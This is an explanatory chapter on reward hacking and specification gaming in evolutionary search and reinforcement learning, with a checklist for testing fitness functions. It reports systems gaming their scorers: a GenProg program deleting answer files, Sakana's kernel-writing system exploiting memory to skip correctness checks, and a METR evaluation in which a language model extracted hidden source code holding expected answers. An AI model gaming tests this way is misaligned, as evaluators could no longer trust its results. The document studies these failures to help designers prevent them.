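A proxy is a quantity that a designer scores instead of the intended objective, usually because it is easier to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case from reinforcement learning. Most people would say the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other players. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

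The trained controller steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have thought it raced very well.

DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as the result of shaping that was not potential-based. This fits the loop, which would have earned nothing under potential-based shaping. However, the points were part of the game's own scoring, not guidance added by OpenAI. The loop would also have earned nothing under Togelius's rule that only the next waypoint counts.

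*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the main source for such cases in evolutionary search, and collects first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures and scored their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its movement.

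Changing a fitness function to prevent one exploit can allow another. Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

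An evolved program can also avoid a penalty while still doing what the penalty was meant to prevent. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, limited processor time to stop repairs that ran for ever. It produced programs that slept for ever, which used no processor time.

### A bug in the game or the simulator

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks on eight Atari games with a simple evolution strategy, using the game score as the fitness. In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms and should complete one level after another. One controller completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The best earlier result was around 24,000.

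The researchers found the behaviour by watching the controllers play. The average score does not show how unreliable the exploit was. Over 30 test games with slightly different starts, the controller that used it averaged 263,242 points, but 22 of the games ended with a low score. The other two training runs on Q*bert produced averages of about 16,700 and 5,100.

A second Q*bert controller repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the lost life. If the first account is right, the loop doesn't require a bug and is another proxy failure, because the game awards points for something other than completing levels.

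A controller can also exploit a bug in its opponent. In a 1997 class competition in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player often won by making a move very far away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the new square, ran out of memory and forfeited. Each win was valid under the rules, so a fitness function that counted wins would not have penalised it. A search that scores players against other programs needs to record how each match ended as well as who won it.

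Results that are too good can reveal a bug. Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions applied a force so large that it overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, so a recorded force of zero counted as perfectly gentle braking.

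### Something that mattered went unmeasured

An evolved lens system performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier study had proposed as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The design met the formal specification, which evidently did not rule out such a lens, perhaps because no optical engineer would have proposed one.

Fitness functions for games have similar gaps. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) cite a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which nothing penalised leaving the play area. The hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. Human players wouldn't need the penalty, because they know that hide-and-seek is played within a limited area.

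A trial also cannot measure how a controller responds to conditions that never vary. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that learn during their lifetime which foods are poisonous. Their best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison had appeared in strict alternation, so a network could eat every second item without looking at any of them. Randomising the order solved the problem. Similarly, if the traffic lights on a route always change at the same moments, a driving controller could rely on their timing without looking at them.

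Tests that reject candidates can also be passed without doing what was meant. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates later rose anyway, because he had used the same inputs in every test and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. After he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Finally, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent.

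### Scoring code within the candidate's reach

A controller that can only steer and brake can access the program that scores it only through bugs. Candidates that are themselves computer programs may have far more access. In another GenProg experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with no answers to compare, the test function gave every candidate a perfect score.

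The Japanese company Sakana AI had a similar problem in 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which combines evolutionary search with language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and tries to make them as fast as possible. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The evaluation code checked whether the kernels' results were correct. According to the company's statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a memory exploit that avoided this check in a number of cases.

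The company's own tests missed the problem, but Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user spotted it after examining some of the kernels. Programs evolved to play games carry the same risk if they share memory with the scorer. Running the scorer as a separate process, with files that candidates cannot change, removes the simplest ways to exploit it.

### What a collection of anecdotes can show

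Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" collection. They count 32 anecdotes in it, grouped under 27 headings. Only 11 of the headings concern badly specified fitness functions or bugs. The rest concern valid solutions that surprised the researchers, or resemblances to biology.

The collection proves that such exploits happen in many kinds of system and to experienced people, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The 90 stories would represent one experiment in ten if they came from 900 experiments, but only one in 10,000 if they came from 900,000. The people who answered the call presumably had a good story, and the selection favoured the best ones. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people can't submit exploits they didn't notice, and one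 that adds 5% to a score is much harder to notice than a somersaulting pole.

Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common, and that its most frequent form is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This is expert opinion, though it may well be right, since they have run a great many such experiments. They suggest a survey to measure how common these surprises are.

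### Controlled experiments with nine proxies

Pan and colleagues deliberately provoked the problem using reinforcement learning. In four simulated environments, they defined a true reward to represent the intended objective, and nine flawed versions of it, called proxies. They trained controllers on a proxy and scored them on the true reward. They then varied the size of the neural networks, changing the number of weights by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

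| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | no | no |
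| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid (Atari) | A penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | yes | no |

Average speed is a bad proxy that can look reasonable. In one task scored on average speed, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The learned controller drives some of them, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

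Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven drive at 25 m/s and cover three kilometres in 120 seconds. If it keeps waiting, the ten drive at 30 m/s and take 100 seconds, while the eleventh is still waiting when the trial ends after 600 seconds. Waiting therefore raises the average speed from 25 to 27.3 m/s, but it also raises the average commuting time from 120 to 145 seconds.

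Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change of behaviour a phase transition. The proxy looks harmless below a certain network size, so results from small networks give little warning. The researchers also varied capabilities other than network size. When the traffic controller could set its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, even though larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy. A "no" in the table therefore does not guarantee that a proxy is safe.

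A proxy reward can be unsafe even when it correlates strongly with the true reward. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell, and it was weaker in trained controllers than in barely trained ones. A designer who checks a fitness function on early controllers will therefore tend to overestimate how well it matches the true reward.

In these experiments, wrong weights did less damage than wrong quantities. True reward fell with only one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, compared with four of the five that replaced a quantity, left one out or measured it in only one place. Nine proxies are too few to establish a general rule, and the results don't show how often real designers make these mistakes, because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves. Whether a controller failed also sometimes depends on whose objective counts as the true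 one. The larger insulin controllers reduced the patient's medical risk, and they count as failures only because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money.

With the penalty for shooting, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which mostly agreed with the game score. But some controllers exploited the proxy in a way nobody had planned, by triggering a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.

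Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad controllers automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of the three detectors they report picked out the worse of two controllers less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later work compares proxy and objective in the same way for systems that write code. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs with three leading language models. The models improve programs against one set of tasks, and the researchers score the results on another. The study describes reward hacking, as such exploits are usually called in reinforcement learning, as a central failure mode of these systems. Because it covers code for graphics chips and algorithms, it offers only indirect evidence on whether larger driving networks would show the sudden changes that Pan and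 colleagues saw.

### When the score leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much a flawed score can be trusted. It models a world with limited resources, in which a person values several attributes and a machine's objective includes only some of them. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

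To see why conditions are needed, suppose a car has ten units to divide between speed s and clearance c from other traffic, and its fitness is s alone. The table gives two versions of what the designer might really value.

| Speed s | Clearance c | Fitness | Value if ln s + ln c | Value if √s + √c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
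| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 | 3.19 |

Under both versions, fitness and value rise together up to a speed of 5, after which every gain in fitness lowers the value. With logarithms, the value falls without limit as the clearance approaches zero, but with square roots it never drops below 3.16, so the omission does limited harm however long the search runs.

Limited resources are a realistic premise for driving, because tyres have only so much grip, and comfort, fuel and clearance all compete with speed. Indefinite optimisation is less realistic, because a car has a top speed, trials end and the search stops after some number of generations. The possible loss is also limited in a racing game, but a driver on a real road can kill someone, so a lower limit on the value may not be reassuring there.

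Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes can improve if the objective refers to the full state of the world or if a person updates the objective over time. A simulator gives the fitness function access to the full state, but the designer still has to know which parts of it matter. Sims and Krcah updated their fitness functions each time they saw what the creatures did, and Krcah's first update was not enough.

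### When a proxy cannot be exploited

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if an increase in its expected return can never come with a decrease in the expected true return. They prove that hardly any useful proxy meets this definition for a broad class of policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it, including those that choose the same actions with slightly different probabilities. Then any two reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other must rank all the policies the same way, unless one of the functions gives every policy the same return.

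The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is how often policy π takes action a in state s, on average and after any discounting, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. Suppose the true score is one point per kilometre driven minus 3 points per collision, and the proxy deducts only 2 per collision. A variant that drives 0.025 km further with 0.01 more collisions per trial raises the proxy score by 0.005 points and lowers the true score by 0.005. If every small variation is available, then whenever the weights differ, some variation will raise the proxy score while lowering the true score.

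With a finite set of policies, a proxy can avoid this. The four cars from the section on penalties provide an example.

| Car | Distance | Collisions | True score (3 points per collision) | Proxy (3⅓ points per collision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 km | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 km | 1 | 7 | 6.67 |
| C | 10 km | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 km | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy gives C and the parked car the same score, but it never reverses the true order of a pair, so it is unhackable without being equivalent to the true score. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their version lacked: the policies' visit counts d must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, a weighted sum of the counts can only rise, fall or stay constant along that line, so a proxy that gives any two of the policies different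 scores either matches the true order completely or reverses it.

These premises only partly fit an evolutionary search. The grid world has finitely many controllers, and a search with 200 controllers and 200 generations tests at most 40,000. But the finite result shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The designer would need to know the true score to construct it, and can't list in advance which controllers the search will test. Both theorems concern rewards that are summed over the steps of a trial, so they do not directly cover a rule that ranks drivers by lap time, or a score like CARLA's that multiplies progress by a penalty factor.

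The definition is also stricter than most designers need. A proxy counts as hackable if it swaps two very bad drivers at the bottom of the ranking, even if it ranks the best driver first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore starts from an existing base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as a controller optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one.

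A designer who has a hand-written driver can apply this test directly if they can judge the intended objective. The CoastRunners boat would fail the test if compared with human players who finish the race. An exploit can pass if it still beats the base policy, so a weak hand-written driver would make the test too easy.

### Whether the specification or the search is at fault

When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and his team asked why the physicists' model had allowed this. The physicists corrected the model, the next search produced a result that broke a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

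The team's reply reflects a common view of exploits, that the search optimised the function it was given and the fault lies in the specification. OpenAI likewise attributes its boat's behaviour to a misspecified reward. On this view, calling a controller a cheat is pointless because it had no access to the intention behind the score.

The view also explains why the same kind of search produces welcome surprises. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. For the case in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they had thought impossible, the search found a gait in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. They counted this as a success because they wanted a wide range of gaits for damaged robots. If they had penalised foot contact to make the robot tread lightly,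 the same gait would have been an exploit.

Even when the specification is at fault, the search affects whether a controller exploits the flaw. The same traffic proxy led small networks to merge and large ones to block the slip road. On Q*bert, one of three runs of the simple evolution strategy found the million-point bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran a rival evolution strategy three times, training on the same score for the same length of time, and none of those runs averaged more than 12,775. A flaw in a fitness function can therefore go unnoticed for years until someone runs a larger or luckier search.

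## Checking a fitness function before and after the search

A designer can find many flaws in a fitness function before running a search by working out what score it would give to a few imagined trials. Other flaws appear only in the finished controllers, and finding them takes fresh trials, new tracks and measurements that the search did not use.

### Eight checks on paper

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions, most of which work equally well for fitness functions. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They tried to establish every detail of the reward in ten of these papers, mostly by writing to the authors, and could calculate the score of an imagined drive for nine of the ten.

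| Check | What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for ways of driving, with no guarantee that the best controller stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Two trials that people would rank one way and the function ranks the other | 7 of 9 functions scored a drive that crashes half way above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The collision rate at which driving and parking score the same | None of the 9 required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old |
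| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained controllers that raises the score | No blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about that no term measures | All 10 functions missed at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the controller behaves | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
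| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, termination rules or step length | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

Failing any of the first five checks is a fault in the function, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. This division is debatable. Knox and colleagues also treated a missing attribute as a warning in an earlier version of the paper, and they call their judgement of which attributes were missing highly subjective.

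Deciding what counts as shaping also takes judgement. Clear cases include points for staying near the middle of the lane, not changing lanes and steering straight. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, eight used shaping. None separated it from the real objective or discussed whether it changed which controller was best. Potential-based shaping would have prevented such a change. The designers of one racing controller acknowledged that it missed the best line partly because their reward kept it in the middle of the track.

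A fitness function with no blatant loopholes may still have subtle ones. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already noticed the worst loopholes and adjusted the weights until they disappeared. To find the remaining ones, they suggest taking a recorded trial that contains some bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. Suppose a driver clips a barrier at a bend and scores 812, and the same lap without the contact would take slightly longer and score 809. The function then rewards hitting the barrier. If the clean lap would score 815, the function ranks the two laps correctly and the search hasn't found the better line.

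### Comparing pairs of trials

The preference check only needs people to judge which of two drives was better. They can often do this at once, though they find it hard to say how many points a drive deserves. The reward published with the CARLA simulator, as Knox and colleagues describe it, shows how a function can fail. It gives 1 point for each metre along the route and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route scores about 500, while a parked car scores 0. The only real deterrent is that the crash ends the trial, so the car can't earn the other 500 points.

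Other pairs reveal less obvious faults. Suppose one taxi always stops half way to the destination, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A score for the share of the route completed gives both an average of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels, and most passengers would probably agree. To make the score reflect this preference, a designer has to add a bonus for arriving.

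*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match those of a person. The metric relies on people's answers and, according to the paper, can mislead if those answers don't reflect what they really believe. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards in 2024 and called for a framework for validating them.

### The collision rate that a penalty tolerates

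A fitness function can rank a guaranteed crash below parking and still favour very dangerous driving. To find out how much danger the function allows, the designer can calculate the indifference point, the collision rate at which driving and parking score the same.

Suppose a completed trip of d kilometres earns R points and parking earns 0. A car that crashes half way has earned R/2, loses P points for the collision and goes no further. If a driver completes s trips for every trip that ends in a crash, its total for those trips is

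s · R + R/2 − P

This equals the parked car's score when s = P/R − 1/2. The driver has then covered s full trips and one half trip, so the distance per collision is

(P/R − 1/2) · d + d/2 = P · d / R

If the car earns 1 point per kilometre, R equals d and the tolerated rate is one collision every P kilometres. With a penalty of 100 points, ten times the reward for a 10-kilometre trip, driving still outscores parking for any car that goes more than 100 kilometres between collisions. If P is smaller than R/2, there is no indifference point, because even a car that always crashes halfway outscores a parked one. Seven of the nine published functions had a penalty below R/2.

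The other two functions also scored driving above parking at collision rates far higher than people's. Knox and colleagues compared these rates with the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, and with 37 times that rate, a rough estimate for drunk drivers of that age. Even under the strictest function, which used the penalty of 1000 · (v² + 0.5) described earlier, a controller that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking.

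These comparisons are rough. The police never hear about many minor collisions, whereas a simulator can record every contact. One of the nine functions was also written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The same calculation works for games whenever a player can choose between a safe option and a gamble:

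p = (safe score − losing score) / (winning score − losing score)

Here p is the chance of success at which both options score the same on average. Suppose a player can finish a level now for 1,000 points or go back for a bonus first. With the bonus it would finish on 1,200, but if it runs out of time it dies with 300. The formula gives 700/900, or 0.78, so going back scores higher on average whenever the chance of success is above 78%. A designer who mainly wants the player to finish levels would probably find that threshold too low, and could raise it by lowering the score for dying.

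Choosing an acceptable rate for real roads is harder. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, which would make the weights unnecessary. For deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar after other costs, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometres. Comfort and obedience to the law are much harder to price.

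An untrained controller can learn to stay parked if the collision penalty is realistic, so Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training. They would still define the task by the realistic penalty, because the harm done by a collision doesn't depend on how well the controller currently drives. They also suggest starting from a controller that already drives fairly well. They have not tested these ideas and list a demonstration as future work.

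### Tuning the function until the controller behaves

Most designers adjust a reward by trial and error until the trained controller behaves well. Knox and colleagues accept this when the designer is tuning shaping that is separate from the real objective, or correcting the objective after a controller's behaviour has shown that the objective measures the wrong thing. Sims made such a correction when he let his creatures settle before measuring their movement. In other cases, trial and error may produce weights that work only for one learning algorithm, on one set of roads, after one length of training.

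Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people at four American universities design a reward in a one-hour session. Most were doctoral students, though having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify.

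The task was deliberately small, with one agent on a grid that has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants set four numbers, one reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

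Booth and colleagues then computed the best strategy under each submitted reward and compared its true score with the highest achievable. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right strategy, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever, much as a driver with badly chosen penalties scores best by staying parked.

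This participant ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match, and 83% of the participants reasoned similarly. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up, so a small reward collected at every step can exceed a large one that takes many steps to reach. Nearly all participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true score alone.

To find out whether participants had fitted their reward to one algorithm, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward they had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried an earlier reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of the algorithms. One person abandoned a reward that averaged about 28 steps without hunger per trial under one algorithm,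 and submitted one that averaged 0.2.

That case is extreme, and the 68% probably overstates the problem. An earlier reward counted as better if it gained 20,000 steps over 5,000 trials, an average of only four steps per 200-step trial. The average participant tried about four rewards, which gave about nine comparisons per person in which this could happen.

A larger experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores cover all of training, so they partly reflect how fast the agents learned, and all the results come from one small grid world.

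A designer can unknowingly tune a fitness function to suit one evolutionary search's population size, mutation rate and trial length. The simplest test is to repeat the search with the same function but different settings. If the new controllers drive badly, the first result depended partly on the settings.

### Lucky scores and fresh trials

The controller that comes out on top of a search usually owes part of its lead to luck. A controller's score is its true quality plus some noise from the traffic, the opponents or the starting position, and selection favours both. If quality and noise follow normal distributions, the expected true lead over the population's average is

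true lead = observed lead · q / (q + e/n)

where q is the variance of true quality among the controllers, e is the variance of the noise in one trial and n is the number of trials behind each score. If quality and noise vary equally and each controller gets one trial, a lead of 10 points should shrink to 5 on fresh trials. With four trials each it should shrink to 8, and with nine to 9.

In the extreme case, all the controllers are equally good and the winner's lead is entirely luck. If 200 identical controllers each run one trial and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 27 points above the average.

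*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports this effect in an evolutionary search for programs that use small language models to write code. Scores fell by 5–7% when they were averaged over five runs instead of taken from one. The best program after retesting did not come from the search with the highest score. Each generation was tested on only 25 problems, so one lucky answer could raise a score by four percentage points.

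Some searches therefore retest controllers during the search. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) evolves varied players of a cooperative card game. Each new player plays 100 matches, then the player that currently holds its place plays another 100, in case the holder's earlier score was lucky. *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that keeps a champion, retests it every round and averages all its results. A challenger must run at least as many trials as the champion before the method compares their means.

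Retesting during the search can also do harm. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analyses simple search methods mathematically and finds that they cope much better with noise if they never retest a parent. A parent with an undeserved high score does limited damage, because a candidate that deserves the score is usually nearby. But if a good parent gets an unlucky second score, worse offspring can replace it, and near the best solution most offspring are worse. The method with a champion is less exposed to this because it averages the new result with the old ones. The analysis covers only simple problems and only the search itself, so it gives no reason to trust the winner's score afterwards.

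After the search, the designer should run each of perhaps the ten best controllers on 100 new seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random events. Using the same seeds for all ten makes the comparison fairer because every controller meets the same traffic. Luck still slightly affects which controller scores best, so the designer should report the winner's score on another set of new seeds.

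Rare violations take many more trials to detect. A driver that crashes in 1% of trials has a 5% chance of completing 300 without a crash. To show with 95% confidence that a driver averages at least 100,000 kilometres between collisions, a designer would need about 300,000 collision-free kilometres. If the penalty is set to allow one collision per 100 kilometres, the designer would need only about 300 kilometres.

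### Tracks and opponents the search never used

Testing a driving controller on other tracks can reveal that it has adapted to the track where it evolved, which new seeds on the same track can't do. One RARS driver was very fast on the simple track where it evolved but couldn't complete a lap of Sepang. Unfamiliar levels and opponents serve the same purpose for a game-playing controller.

A controller may do poorly on a new track because it learned the old track too well or because the fitness function is wrong for the new one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and that the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour in others. For instance, a function that rewards speed and penalises collisions with walls may work well on a walled circuit, but on an open one it would not penalise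 cutting across the grass.

The designer can tell which of the two causes is responsible by running the search again on the new track with the same fitness function. If the new controller drives well, the old one was too specialised. If it scores well but drives badly, the function needs changing.

A set of test tracks should include some that look easy as well as difficult ones, because difficulty doesn't reliably predict which tracks will expose a faulty reward. The grid-world study supports testing on difficult tracks, since many more rewards failed in the layouts with food and water far apart. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks the test environments most likely to expose a faulty driving reward. In simulated design sessions, it did better than picking environments at random or picking those that looked hardest. One of the useful environments was an almost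 empty road with two other cars, on which the controller crashed.

Once the designer has adjusted the function in response to a result on a test track, that track is no longer a fair test of the function. The designer needs to keep some tracks back until the end, or at least leave the tracks that influenced the design out of the reported results.

### Held-out measures and watching the controller

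A held-out measure is a test that the search never used, applied to the finished controller. It might be the smallest gap to another car, the time spent off the track or the number of times other drivers had to brake. Recording it in every generation takes little extra work and can show when the search went wrong. If fitness keeps rising while the gap to other cars keeps shrinking, the later controllers are probably gaining points by taking risks.

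The measure stops being an independent check if the designer uses it to select controllers. A designer who rejects 20 controllers for driving too close and keeps the 21st has in effect added a term to the fitness function, and needs another measure to check the result.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how far a score can differ from a person's judgement. The paper compares automatic methods for writing rewards and revising them after each round of reinforcement learning. Two of its authors watched recordings of the trained robots and rated how well each completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. They then compared their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores.

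| Benchmark | Typical task | Correlation between score and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm presses a button | 0.78 |
| Assistax | A robot scratches a patient's itch | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A human-shaped robot walks or crawls | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs when they were supposed to be walking or crawling. To check that the problem wasn't specific to reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward. Any designer can also score hand-written controllers before starting a search, such as ones that make a car circle, stand still or drive at full speed until it hits something.

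Watching recordings can also miss problems. The robot that scratched the patient's arm scored well on the main reward but at one point pressed with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a recording, and the robot got its poor score from a separate measure meant to reflect human preferences. Camera angles can also hide the outcome. In the same study, an AI model scored some recordings that didn't clearly show what it was supposed to judge. People who inspected the recordings found the problem, and the researchers rendered those recordings again.

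This is a very small study, and its two raters agreed much better on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it looked natural (0.54). But the extreme cases don't depend on close agreement between raters. For a driving controller, the practical lesson is to display speed, distance to other cars and contact force next to the picture. It also helps to review a mix of trials. The highest-scoring ones are the most likely to contain an exploit, the lowest-scoring ones show how the controller fails, and a few picked at random show how it usually drives.

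### How a test should count violations

Even a careful final test can produce very different results depending on how the designer counts violations. Suppose a driver finishes six of ten trials cleanly, finishes two by cutting across the grass and crashes in the other two. Its success rate is 60% if the designer counts the two shortcut trials as failures, 75% if the designer discards them and 80% if they count as successes.

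An evaluation of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the effect can be. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that it completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

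| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All of them also depend on how many of the cheating attempts it detected.

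Discarding the doubtful trials changes the test. It left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. If a driver cuts corners only at hairpins, discarding those trials would likewise base its success rate mostly on the easier parts of the track. Counting violations as failures also has a drawback, because a controller that broke the rules might have been able to succeed without doing so. The result then describes what the controller does under the rules, which is usually what a designer of drivers wants to know. It is best to choose how to treat violations before seeing any results, and to publish the number of violations so that others can recalculate the score.

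### A checklist

1. Write down the intended objective in words, and mark every term in the function that measures something else.
2. Score a few pairs of imagined trials whose order is obvious, including a parked car and a crash half way.
3. Calculate the collision rate that the penalty tolerates, P · d / R, and compare it with the rate you would accept.
4. Score some deliberately bad controllers written by hand.
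5. Before the search, set aside seeds, tracks and at least one measure, and decide how the final test will count violations.
6. After the search, retest the best few controllers on new seeds with the realistic penalty. Choose one and measure it again on seeds that none of them has met.
7. Test it on the tracks you set aside. If it drives badly there, repeat the search on those tracks to find out whether the function is at fault.
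8. Check the held-out measure and watch the best, the worst and some random trials.
9. If you change the function, start again from step 2 and replace any test material that influenced the change.

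## Letting people or language models supply the fitness function

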